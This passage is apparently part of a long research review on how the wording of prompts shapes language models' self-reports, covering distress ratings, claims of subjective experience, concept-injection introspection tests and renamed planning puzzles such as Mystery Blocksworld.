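The researchers' best reply to these concerns is that the identity scores changed with the data. Removing the images roughly halved the score, which should not have happened if Gemini had taken its answer from the prompt and ignored its sensors. This is a good answer to the claim that the data played no part.

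The tests that removed sensor data are a weaker answer to the claim that the wording suggested a machine and the data determined which one. Removing the images mainly changed the type of machine the model said it was, and it also changed the prompt. Removing the encoder or IMU data raised the identity score. This shows that the score responded to the input, but it doesn't show that the model used those readings well.

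Dellibarda Varela writes that the system started from "minimal initialization", told only that it was a new being in a dynamic environment, but the full prompt contained much more. It would be more accurate to say that Gemini identified a mobile robot from sensor data and a prompt with several hints that pointed to a machine.

The substitution still removed the most direct labels, and "LiDAR" would probably have been a stronger cue than most of those that remained. But the researchers reported no run with the technical terms, so the effect of removing them is unknown. The original terms might have raised the identity score a lot, or hardly at all if the other cues were already enough.

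A run with the technical terms would also need a different rubric. Under the existing one, a model that had read "LiDAR" and "encoders" could earn a higher score just by repeating them, and an experimenter could mistake the gain for better self-knowledge.

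## Reports of distress and experience under changed wording

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested both a loaded and a plain description of the same tool, a comparison missing from the robot study. The loaded description used words about strain and relief, while the model's situation stayed the same.

Szeider calls the method semantic invariance testing. If a self-report reflects how a task is going, it should stay the same when only the meaning of the surrounding text changes. As with other consistency checks, passing the test doesn't prove that a report is accurate.

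### A tool that relieved strain in name only

Szeider asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to submit data through a tool until the system accepted it. The system rejected every submission with a new requirement, and Szeider didn't tell the models that the task was impossible. Each model did ten runs in each of five conditions, for 200 runs in total.

With every tool call, the model had to describe its state in a few words and rate it from 1 ("at ease") to 7 ("maximum distress"). It also had a second tool that didn't help with the task. In the main condition, this tool was called "reset_state" and had a description recommending it for "elevated processing strain or resistance". When called, it returned a message that the system was back at baseline. In the control condition, the tool checked the system's status and reported that all services were running normally.

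Two more conditions varied the description and the reply separately. One kept the relief description but used a plainer reply, which stated only that the processing state had been reset. The other kept the original reply but described the tool more plainly, as offering a reset and "a fresh start". This plainer description is a generic substitution because it refers to the same tool without mentioning strain, resistance or recalibration.

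Szeider compared the rating that came with each use of the second tool with the rating at the next call. The average change was −1.17 points with the full relief wording and −1.29 with the relief description alone. The results for each model were as follows:

| Model | Relief description, relief reply | Relief description, plain reply | Plain description, relief reply | Status tool (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
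| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.49 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | −1.14 | −0.90 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −1.65 | −1.61 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −1.59 | −0.63 | −0.57 |

The first and third columns of numbers differ only in the description, so comparing them isolates the effect of the generic substitution. In GPT-5.1, the drop disappeared, although this model's ratings were already too low to fall much. In Grok, the drop shrank by more than half, to about the same size as with the status tool. Opus's drop shrank by about 40%, and Gemini's did not shrink. Szeider concludes that the description was the main cause, which fits the results for GPT-5.1 and Grok much better than those for Gemini, where either the description or the reply was enough to cause the drop.

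The same substitution can therefore remove a priming effect in one model and have no effect on another. Szeider didn't combine the plain description with the plain reply, so the effect of a fully generic version of this tool is unknown. That version would still convey the idea of a reset, which is itself a cue.

The timing of the calls may explain part of the drop. The relief description recommended the tool for moments of strain, so the models may have used it when their ratings were at a peak, and ratings tend to fall after a peak. A model might also report extra strain when it calls a strain-relief tool, to be consistent with its choice. Szeider argues that the control deals with the timing problem because the models also chose when to use the status tool. But that tool's description didn't mention strain, so there is little reason to expect that the models used it at the same moments.

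Ratings over the whole session are better evidence. Between the first ten calls and those after the fortieth, Grok's average rating rose by 2.78 points with the status tool but only 1.26 with the relief tool. The other models showed the same pattern, although Gemini's difference was small. The ratings rose as the failures accumulated, which also suggests that they were not meaningless.

Szeider also kept the loaded words but added an instruction that described words such as "strain" and "baseline" as cosmetic and asked the models to base their ratings only on task outcomes. Ratings still fell by 1.12 points in Grok and 2.41 in Gemini, though one unusual run distorted Gemini's figure and a simple average gives 1.71. Opus stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison. For Grok, the plainer description seems to have worked better than the instruction, while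 neither helped with Gemini.

The lower ratings don't prove that the reports were false. Szeider compares the tool to a sugar pill, which can reduce a patient's pain because the patient expects it to. Similarly, the description may have changed something inside the model, which the model then reported accurately. A more ordinary explanation is that the models, which didn't know the task was impossible, reasonably expected a reset to fix the problem. In any of these cases, a lower rating is not evidence that the task was going better.

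### What a named scale measures

Szeider varied the words around the tool but used the same rating scale, from ease to distress, in every condition, including the control. Such a scale presupposes some level of distress to rate, much as Loftus's question presupposed a barn. Because the scale didn't change, it can't by itself explain the differences between conditions, but it makes the absolute ratings hard to interpret. A 5 might reflect distress in the model, or it might just be a plausible rating after a long series of rejections.

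The models' descriptions in their own words changed much less than the ratings. After the relief tool, the share of positive descriptions rose from 34.5% to 39.4% and the share of negative ones fell from 11.1% to 9.5%, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Sorting the descriptions into only three categories may have hidden smaller changes. Still, the size of the effect may depend partly on asking for a number on a distress scale.

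Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, investigated what such ratings measure. In the revised version, *Don't Ask*, they tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters in 100 conversations each. At every turn, they asked the model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was from 0 to 9. They put each question to a separate copy of the conversation, so the model never saw its earlier ratings. In Szeider's experiment, the model could presumably see its earlier ratings, which could influence the later ones.

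Probes measure how far a model's internal activations lean towards one of two contrasting states, such as happy and sad. Asking the question shifted the probed state. The model's ratings shared 13.6% of their variance with the state after the question, but only 2.0% with the state before it, which is the one an experimenter usually wants to know.

The ratings were also not specific to the state named in the question. The rating matched the probe for its own state better than the probes for the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. For example, a rating of happiness might track the probe for interest more closely. A model's rating of itself was related to its rating of the user almost as strongly as to its rating of "the assistant", which is another name for the model.

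An experimenter therefore can't assume that a scale measures happiness because the question contains the word "happy". After the question, the probes may also partly detect the model preparing its number, which would exaggerate the 13.6%. Martorell and Bianchi used only one wording for each state, so their results don't show whether a more generic scale would be better. The first version of their paper more optimistically described numeric self-reports as a viable tool for tracking internal states.

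### An opening prompt that avoided consciousness

Another way to reduce priming is to withhold the loaded words until the end. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) tested whether models would claim to have experiences after attending to their own processing. Their opening prompt told the model to "focus on any focus itself", stay with the present state and keep feeding its output back into its input. They designed the prompt to avoid mentioning consciousness or experience, and to avoid the words "you" and "your".

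After the model replied, the researchers asked it about the current state of the interaction: "what, if anything, is the direct subjective experience?" A judge model then labeled the answer as reporting an experience or not. Of the three control conditions, one opened with a request for a history of the Roman Empire, one opened with a request for ideas about consciousness, and one consisted of only the final question. The table shows how often each model reported an experience in 50 trials per condition.

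| Model | Final question only | Ideas about consciousness | Roman history | Focus on focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 100% | 22% | 82% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 (each) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% |

The experiment used loaded words in its final question, even though the opening prompt may have avoided them. The phrase "the direct subjective experience" implies that there is one, but "if anything" weakens the implication.

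Berg and colleagues can answer this objection with their controls. Every condition ended with the same question, and six of the seven models almost never reported an experience in the control conditions. Even first asking a model to write about consciousness had almost no effect. This is a good argument that neither the final question nor the topic of consciousness was enough to produce the claims in those six models.

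The opening prompt may still not have been neutral, because it told the model to avoid "abstract, third-person explanations". A typical denial in the control conditions was "As an AI language model, I do not have direct subjective experience", which is close to the kind of explanation the prompt ruled out. The control prompts contained no such rule, so a model that followed the opening prompt strictly had fewer ways to answer "no".

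Berg and colleagues tested five versions of the opening prompt and found consistently high rates of reported experience, but every version had a similar rule against abstract or third-person language. The version they label the original also contains "your focus", although they write that the prompt avoided "your". A more informative control would keep the rule and change the object of attention, for example to an imagined candle flame.

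Claude 4 Opus reported an experience in every trial when asked only the final question, but in only 22% of trials when it had first written about consciousness. Berg and colleagues suggest that explicit mentions of consciousness trigger a cautious answer the model learned in training. If so, removing a loaded word can make a "yes" more likely because it no longer triggers the trained "no".

The judge may also have been too generous. The paper presents "I cannot identify a clear subjective experience" as a representative answer from Claude 4 Opus when given only the final question, yet the judge counted all 50 trials in that condition as reports of experience. Either the example came from outside those trials, or the judge counted expressions of uncertainty as claims of experience.

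Berg and colleagues also asked each model to describe its current state in five adjectives. Different models gave more similar answers after the self-referential prompt (average similarity 0.657) than after the history prompt (0.628) or in the other two control conditions (about 0.6). They consider this hard to explain as role-play, since different companies trained the models separately. A simpler explanation is that the models reused words from the prompt. Typical adjectives after the self-referential prompt were "focused", "present", "disciplined" and "self-referential", which all echo its wording. After the history prompt, which asked for an "informative text", the models often chose "informative" and "historical".

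Their better evidence against role-play comes from an experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, in which they suppressed or amplified internal features associated with deception and role-play, then asked the model directly whether it was conscious. After the self-referential prompt, it said yes in 96% of trials with the features suppressed and 16% with them amplified. If the claims were role-play, suppressing these features should have made them less common. But Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, point out that the intervention may change what the model believes about itself rather than whether it reports its belief honestly.

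Kaiser and Enderby also put a similar self-referential prompt before 51 yes-or-no questions about sentience. The average probability of "yes" for the model itself rose in all three models they tested:

| Model | "Yes" about itself, normal prompt | "Yes" about itself, self-referential prompt | "Yes" about humans, normal prompt | "Yes" about humans, self-referential prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32b | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
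| Llama3.1-70b | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

A few questions accounted for most of the increase, including one about whether the model could attend to its own mental states. The opening prompt had just told it to do something very similar. In Qwen and Llama, the prompt also greatly lowered the models' stated confidence that humans are sentient. The prompt therefore seems to have pushed their answers towards 50% in general, rather than specifically raising their confidence that they are sentient themselves.

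Balani and Panda (2026), in *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, measured how much Gemini's answers varied over 30 runs of each question. On a scale where 0 means all answers have the same meaning, questions about the model's experience scored 0.343 when they followed an opening prompt from Berg and colleagues. Open philosophical questions scored 0.192, and questions with a known answer scored 0.105. Only the questions about experience followed the opening prompt, so the extra variation could come from either the prompt or the topic.

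### Words the model chose itself

An experimenter can also let the model invent the words instead of choosing them. In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) asked models to make 1,000 numbered observations, or "pulls", of what happened when they processed the question "what are you?" Dadfar asked them to invent words for anything they found and to finish with a single word, or with nothing if they preferred.

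The neutral prompt allowed for both possibilities, with "Something activates. Or nothing does." A deflationary prompt described the model as "statistical pattern-matching with no interiority". In tests on Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Thinking, all 34 final words under the neutral prompt suggested experience, such as "wondering" and "presence". Under the deflationary prompt, 91% of 37 final words were mechanical, and the most common was "process", which appears in both prompts. The framing of the question therefore affected the answers even though the models chose their own words.

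Dadfar then checked whether the invented words corresponded to activity inside the model. Across 50 runs, Llama 3.1 70B used words such as "loop" and "recursive" more often when the strength of its activations changed less from one token to the next (a correlation of 0.44). In 25 runs where it described things like roller coasters and knitting, the correlation was only 0.05, although the model used such words about nine times as often. Dadfar concludes that the words track internal activity only when the model is examining itself.

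The evidence for Llama is weaker than it looks. With so few runs, a standard test of the difference between 0.44 and 0.05 gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the difference could be due to chance. The word "pull", which came from the prompt and describes no internal state, had a correlation of 0.40, which suggests that the task's format may explain much of the result. A run with many short, numbered observations might have steadier activations and more words like "loop". Dadfar's example of a descriptive run is an ordinary essay about roller coasters, so it doesn't control for the format.

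The results for another model, Qwen 2.5-32B, are statistically stronger. Its use of "mirror" and related words correlated at 0.62 with slow waves in the strength of its activations, compared with −0.09 when it described lakes and polished metal. But it's unclear why "mirror" would be a good description of slow waves, so the correlation could be real without the word being an accurate report.

The main weakness of letting the model choose its words is that someone has to decide afterwards what an invented word means and which internal measurement it should match, whereas the experimenter at least knows what a generic phrase should refer to. Dadfar grouped the words by meaning and paired each group with a measurement, so the experimenter's choices moved from the prompt to the analysis. Comparing models also becomes harder, because the words that matched internal activity in Llama differed from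 those that did in Qwen.

Dadfar also added a pattern associated with self-examination to Llama's activations. This raised the number of introspective words per 1,000 characters from 13.8 to 16.6 under the neutral prompt and from 10.5 to 13.6 under the deflationary one. Dadfar reports that the difference in prompt wording had about twice the effect of this intervention, measured relative to the variation between runs. In raw counts, both effects were roughly three words per 1,000 characters.

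Dadfar suggests that future work use a stricter test by checking whether activations within a single run become more repetitive in the passages where the model writes "loop".

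## Naming or not naming the event the model is asked about

Distress and experience have everyday names, so an experimenter can ask about them in several ways. But for some facts about a model that have only a technical name, a question that uses a generic phrase instead may no longer refer to what the experimenter wants to know.

### A setting with no everyday name

Sampling temperature, which Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate, is a good example. A language model gives each possible next word a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

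p(word) = exp(z/T) ÷ the sum of exp(z/T) over all words

T is the temperature. Suppose a model prefers one word to another by 9 to 1 at T = 1. At 0.5, the low setting in their examples, the odds become 81 to 1. At 1.5, the high setting, they fall to about 4 to 1, so unlikely words appear more often.

Gemini sometimes took "temperature" to mean body temperature. The question "How varied is your writing?" would avoid this misunderstanding, but the variety of a text also depends on its topic and the user's instructions, so a model could answer correctly without revealing anything about its temperature setting.

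Comșa and Shanahan kept the technical term "temperature" in their prompt. They asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether the model's temperature was high or low. At the low setting, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At the high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". They count this as a minimal form of introspection, because the setting affected the sentence and the sentence led to the answer.

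Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, repeated the test on four newer models but asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one or simply a sentence. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2. The models nearly always answered "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. In a second experiment, the models were no better than chance at judging their own temperature, and no better than other models that judged it from the same sentences.

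Although the models were asked the technical question, they seem to have answered the generic one, about how unusual the sentence was. Keeping the technical term lets researchers ask the right question, but it doesn't guarantee that the model answers it.

### Asking about an injected thought

Concept injection raises the same problem with an event instead of a setting. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used it to give models an internal change that they could report. The main experiment worked as follows:

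1. Lindsey asked the model to "Tell me about" a word, such as "bread", and recorded its internal activations just before it replied. Subtracting the average activations for other words left a pattern specific to bread.
2. On injection trials, Lindsey multiplied this pattern by a chosen strength and added it to the activations at one layer of the model, while the model read the question and replied.
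3. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model's "mind" and would do so on half the trials. It then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and what the thought was about.
4. A judge model counted a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept.

Lindsey also ran control trials with the same prompt but no injection, because a prompt about injected thoughts may itself lead a model to report one.

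Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best-performing models, succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the best layer and strength. None of the publicly released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Unlike "LiDAR", the phrase "injected thought" does not reveal whether the event it names happened, because it appears in the prompt on trials with and without an injection.

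Lindsey also tried leaving the event out of the prompt and asking only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" Opus 4.1 answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. But only 2 of the 50 replies under injection suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. One of these, given after an injection of "amphitheaters", described "architectural spaces layered within my processing".

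The 42% is not an improvement on the earlier 20%, which counts only replies that named the right concept. The generic question also produced false alarms that the technical one had not. Lindsey concludes that the priming in the original prompt improved the model's ability to detect injections. Another possible explanation is that "anything unusual" covers so much that a "yes" is hard to interpret.

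### Seven versions of the prompt

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared seven prompts on two open models, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B, using the same injections for every prompt.

| Prompt | What it told or asked the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Half the trials have an injection | Moderate hit rate, no false alarms |
| Alternative | If it detects nothing, it can discuss any concept it likes | Moderate hit rate, no false alarms |
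| Skeptical | Only 20% of trials have an injection (actually 50%), so be conservative | Moderate hit rate, no false alarms |
| Anti-reward | Detection earns a reward, but naming any concept brings a penalty | Moderate hit rate, no false alarms |
| Structured | Answer in a rigid yes-or-no format | Far fewer hits in Gemma, but not in Qwen |
| Hints | Injections are like "strong associations" or something "on the tip of your tongue" | Fewer hits, more false alarms |
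| Unprompted | Nothing about injection, only "Notice anything unusual?" | Fewer hits, more false alarms |

The "alternative" and "anti-reward" prompts test whether a model claims to detect a thought as an excuse to talk about the concept. Neither removed the effect, which counts against this explanation. Lindsey had also tried the "alternative" wording on Opus 4.1, which still detected 18% of injections.

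The bottom two rows matter most for generic substitution. With both prompts, the models missed more injections and reported more that had not happened. This is a loss of sensitivity, because a change in response bias alone would have moved the hit rate and the false-alarm rate in the same direction.

The result for the "unprompted" version is easy to explain, since the model had no reason to think of an injection. The result for the "hints" version is more surprising because the hints were meant to help. A likely reason is that everyday phrases also describe ordinary states. A model asked what word is "on the tip of your tongue" can name one whether or not anyone has altered its activations.

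Some of the models' tendency not to report injections comes from training rather than the prompt. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about as often when there was one (roughly 40%) as when there wasn't (42.3%). After that training, it gave no false alarms but detected only 10.8% of injections at a low strength. When Macar and colleagues suppressed an internal direction associated with refusing requests, the detection rate rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. A prompt that names the event may therefore have to counteract a trained tendency to deny internal states.

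Naming the event also does not guarantee that a model will report it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes two ways of asking models about injected pain states. One states that researchers may have altered the model's "internal activations", and the other that a researcher can inject "a pattern of activity". Neither mentions pain outside the list of possible answers. The models did not report the injected pain.

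### Suggesting the concept

An experimenter can also hint to the model what was injected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, first repeated Lindsey's experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. They then replaced the model's reply to the explanation of the experiment in the prompt, changing "Ok." to the injected concept, such as "Bread."

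This priming helped the models identify the concept more than it helped them detect an injection. The table gives the largest improvement for each model at any one layer:

| Model | Detected an injection, without → with priming | Named the right concept, without → with priming |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 22.7% → 34.1% | 6.1% → 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.7% → 36.5% | 8.1% → 17.4% |

Neither model falsely reported an injection when the word appeared without one. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models use separate mechanisms to detect an injection and to identify its content.

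The result is also roughly what one would expect from the hint. The word "Bread" appears on both injected and untouched trials, so it gives no information about whether an injection took place, but it does reveal which concept was injected if one was. A reader with a single, general reasoning ability would use the hint in the same way. Because the hint is leading for identification but not for detection, an experimenter should score the two separately.

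The models' wrong guesses are better evidence for separate mechanisms. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", whatever the injected concept was. Qwen apparently detected that something had happened without identifying it, and defaulted to one word. This response bias in naming can inflate scores. The judge model had instructions to accept closely related concepts, so it would presumably have marked "apple" as correct when the injected concept was "fruit", one of the 821 concepts.

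### A difference caused by a longer prompt

Lederman and Mahowald also asked the models whether someone had injected a thought into another model. The injection was still in the model being asked, which had no evidence about the other one. At some early layers, Qwen reported injections much more often when asked about itself than about the other model. In the first version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this difference as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state.

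But the two prompts also differed in length, because the question about the other model came at the end of a long text containing a transcript of the whole exchange. In a follow-up, Lederman and Mahowald kept this long format and replaced "another AI model" with "yourself". Qwen's detection rate stayed low at the early layers. They concluded that the prompt's length, rather than its content, had caused the difference, and withdrew their earlier interpretation.

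The follow-up doesn't isolate the effect of prompt length, because the long prompt also turned a live conversation into a transcript. But changing "another AI model" to "yourself" was not enough to restore the high rate. Another test used a short prompt about another model, called "Chat". Qwen then reported injections in Chat far more often than with the long prompt, though often still less than in itself. Some of the original difference between its reports about itself and about another model may therefore be real.

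Replacing a technical term with generic language can lengthen a text, because technical terms rely on what the reader already knows. "Injected thought" is two words, but explaining the same event without jargon could take a paragraph. If the model's answers then change, the cause could be the missing term or the added text. The robot study's five replacements added only a few words, so length probably mattered little there, but a fuller explanation of each sensor reading could have affected the answers.

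One remedy is to add filler to the technical version until both prompts are equally long. Another is to test the generic version with and without the extra explanation. However, filler can have its own effects, as the next experiment showed.

### Explaining how an injection works

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested how much an explanation helps, mainly using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. The model could therefore answer correctly only by using traces left in its stored calculations. The researchers measured the probability that it would answer "yes".

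When the prompt described the injection but gave no further explanation, the probability of a "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Adding a document about how information from earlier in a conversation can reach later calculations raised the probability of a false "yes" to only 0.8%, but raised that of a correct "yes" to 39.9%. Treating these probabilities as false-alarm and hit rates gives a d′ of about 0.1 without the document and 2.2 with it, so the document greatly increased sensitivity.

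Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tried other documents of similar length: meaningless filler, a history of introspection in human psychology, and a cheerful gardening text that imitated the explanation's opening by telling the model it "may have heard" that vegetables can't grow on a small balcony. With the same description of the injection, none of these raised accuracy above 57%, compared with 70% for the explanation. Accuracy here is the average of the hit rate and the rate of correct denials, so guessing gives 50%.

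Length, a positive tone and the topic of introspection therefore do not account for the improvement. But besides explaining a mechanism, the document stated that claims about the model's inability to introspect were "incorrect", and it included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, which reports that models can sometimes detect injected concepts. The experiment cannot show whether the explanation, the encouragement or the evidence caused the improvement.

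A vaguer prompt worked even better. It told the model that a researcher could make a concept "more salient", without saying how, and asked whether any concept seemed "particularly salient to you right now". Accuracy was 68% without a document and 84% with the meaningless filler. The same filler had a minor effect under the technical description, so the effect of text added only to match length can depend on the prompt's wording.

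The vague prompt removed only the technical mechanism. It still told the model that someone might have changed something and that the change involved a concept, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the poor results of the "unprompted" version in Macar and colleagues' test.

The vague question is also easier to answer. A model can report that a concept is salient simply because the concept is influencing its calculations, without recognising that anyone put it there. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this. The generic wording improved the score but changed what the test measured, from noticing an intervention to noticing a prominent concept.

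Another version of the prompt misnamed the event, telling the model that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights (trained it further) when they had injected a concept. With the explanatory document, accuracy was 84%, compared with 70% for the correct description. Answering "yes" to whether it detected fine-tuning counted as a hit, even though the literal answer was "no". The model seems to have responded to a sign that something had changed and accepted whichever name the prompt supplied.

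The document had the opposite effect on one of the two larger models:

| Model | Accuracy without the document | Accuracy with the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 38% |

With the document, Llama's false-alarm rate was 97%. Its accuracy implies that it said "yes" on about 73% of injection trials, less often than on untouched ones. The explanation made true reports possible in the smaller Qwen model but created false ones in Llama. Only the untouched trials, where the correct answer is "no", reveal this difference. An experimenter who ran only injection trials would have seen "yes" rates of 40% in Qwen and 73% in Llama, and might have concluded that the explanation worked best in Llama.

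The prompt's wording can also determine how a change inside the model affects its reports. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), researchers tested a model that processes images as well as text. They added an extra direction to its activations that made it report injections more often. Under one prompt, the share of injections the model reported rose from zero to 80%, and it correctly identified the concept as an injected thought in 38.7% of trials. It gave one false alarm on 12 neutral images. Under the study's standard prompt, the same direction produced false alarms 83% of the time, including reports of thoughts about "apple" and "happiness". With a prompt adapted from Lindsey's, the model often claimed to see the injected concept in the image.

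### False reports that untouched trials miss

Trials without an injection show whether a prompt alone produces false reports, but not whether an injection makes a model more likely to say yes to any strange question. To test that, an experimenter has to keep the injection and ask about something false.

Lederman and Mahowald asked other questions in the same format as the original. In one, the researcher claimed to be able to give the model hands it could feel, said this would happen on half the trials, and asked whether it had them now. At one of the settings where injection detection worked well, Qwen said yes to this question 29% of the time, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Without an injection, it always answered the cow question correctly.

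Ordinary factual questions had mostly failed to reveal this tendency to say yes. Under injection, Qwen almost never said that penguins live at the North Pole or that it was human. However, it said yes 22.7% of the time when asked whether it had a special interest in fruits, perhaps for the same reason that it kept guessing "apple". A control question therefore needs to resemble the real one. With injections at the same layers, Qwen detected them more often than it claimed to have hands, so a general tendency to say yes probably explains only part of the effect.

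Such controls are easy to misread. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports a test in which Llama-3.1-8B answered the question "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" under injection. The score was the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and it averaged about zero. The researchers took this as evidence against a bias towards "yes". But a score of zero means the two answers were equally likely, whereas a model that rejected the false sum would have a clearly negative score. The scores on this question also correlated at 0.999 with those on the question about injected thoughts, as one would expect if the injection affected both answers in the same way.

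The model may also be unable to distinguish an injection from something odd in the text. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by leaving the activations alone and adding an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X" to the prompt. Models that could detect injections could not reliably distinguish them from these instructions. A report of an "injected thought" may therefore mean only that the model detected something unusual, even when the question names the event precisely.

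*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) reached a more favourable result by replacing words without any injection. Its main task did use injection. A model saw a list of ten labelled words, with a concept injected at one of them or at none, and had to give the label of the injected word or answer "none". Average accuracy on injection trials was 54% for Qwen3-4B, 44% for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 66% for Gemma-3-12B.

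The control left the activations alone and replaced one word in the list with either the concept's name or a random word. The models picked out the replaced word in only 0.9% to 11.1% of trials, and they did not consistently do better when it was the concept's name. The highest figure came from LLaMA with shuffled number labels, where it also wrongly chose a word on 26 of 30 unchanged prompts. If it chose words at random at that rate, it would pick the replaced word about 9% of the time, so even 11.1% is weak evidence that the model noticed the replacement.

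This is good evidence that the visible word alone did not produce the reports. It is weaker evidence that the models can tell an injection from an oddity in the text, because a new word hardly stands out in a list of unrelated words. The instruction in Singh and colleagues' test stood out much more, so the two results are compatible.

Zou and colleagues also injected random patterns of the same size as the concept patterns. The models located these no more than 7% of the time, and reported an injection about as often as when nothing was injected. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the content of an injection and not merely to a disturbance, which conflicts with Lederman and Mahowald's account. However, they used the 300 concepts that the models had located most accurately in earlier tests, and did not select the random patterns this way. A fairer comparison would use either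 unselected concepts or random patterns selected in a similar way.

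## Replacing names with meaningless ones

Generic substitution keeps part of a term's meaning, but an experimenter can also choose a name unrelated to what it refers to. The effects of such names are easiest to study in tasks with known answers, such as puzzles.

### The same puzzle in other words

In Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle, the solver has to turn one arrangement of blocks into another. The solver has four moves: picking up a block from the table, putting it down, stacking it on another block and unstacking it. The solver can hold only one block at a time, and can't pick up a block that has another on top.

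Mystery Blocksworld keeps these rules but replaces the words. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gives the text of the prompt, and *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists which word replaces which. The first move changes as follows:

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Pick up a block | Attack an object |
| Conditions | The block is clear and on the table, and the hand is empty | Province object, Planet object, Harmony |
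| Becomes true | The hand is holding the block | Pain object |
| Becomes false | The block is clear and on the table, and the hand is empty | Province object, Planet object, Harmony |

Swapping the words turns any solution to one version into a solution to the other, and the two versions are identical to a conventional planning program. The benchmark *PlanBench* (2022) includes both versions to test whether models plan from the stated rules or from associations with familiar words.

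Early language models solved far fewer planning problems when the names in them were changed. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave models 600 problems with three to five blocks. Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems and 0.8% of the renamed ones. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the ordinary problems but only one renamed problem. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from 97.8% to 52.8%. With random strings as names and a more formal prompt, it solved 37.3%.

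Newer models lose much less. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 much harder tasks from eight kinds of planning problem, including Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks. They then replaced every name with a random string.

| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
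| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

The best conventional planner solved 234 tasks with either set of names, so Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched it even with the meaningless ones. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved an average of 97% of the problems in four of the easier PlanBench sets, including Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 did much worse without the researchers' planning system.

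Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance dropped only slightly on the renamed tasks, but it used many more reasoning tokens on them and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536.

In its written reasoning, the model also often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure, a cue that renaming could not remove. For example, it identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, although every name was a random string. But recognition doesn't seem to explain the model's success, since the model solved seven fewer tasks both among the four kinds it recognised and among the four it never recognised.

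### Swapping true synonyms

Drug names provide a case in which both the old and the new name are correct and in common use. Ibuprofen, for example, is the generic name of the drug in Advil. ("Generic" here means the official name of the substance, which need not be a broader or plainer term.)

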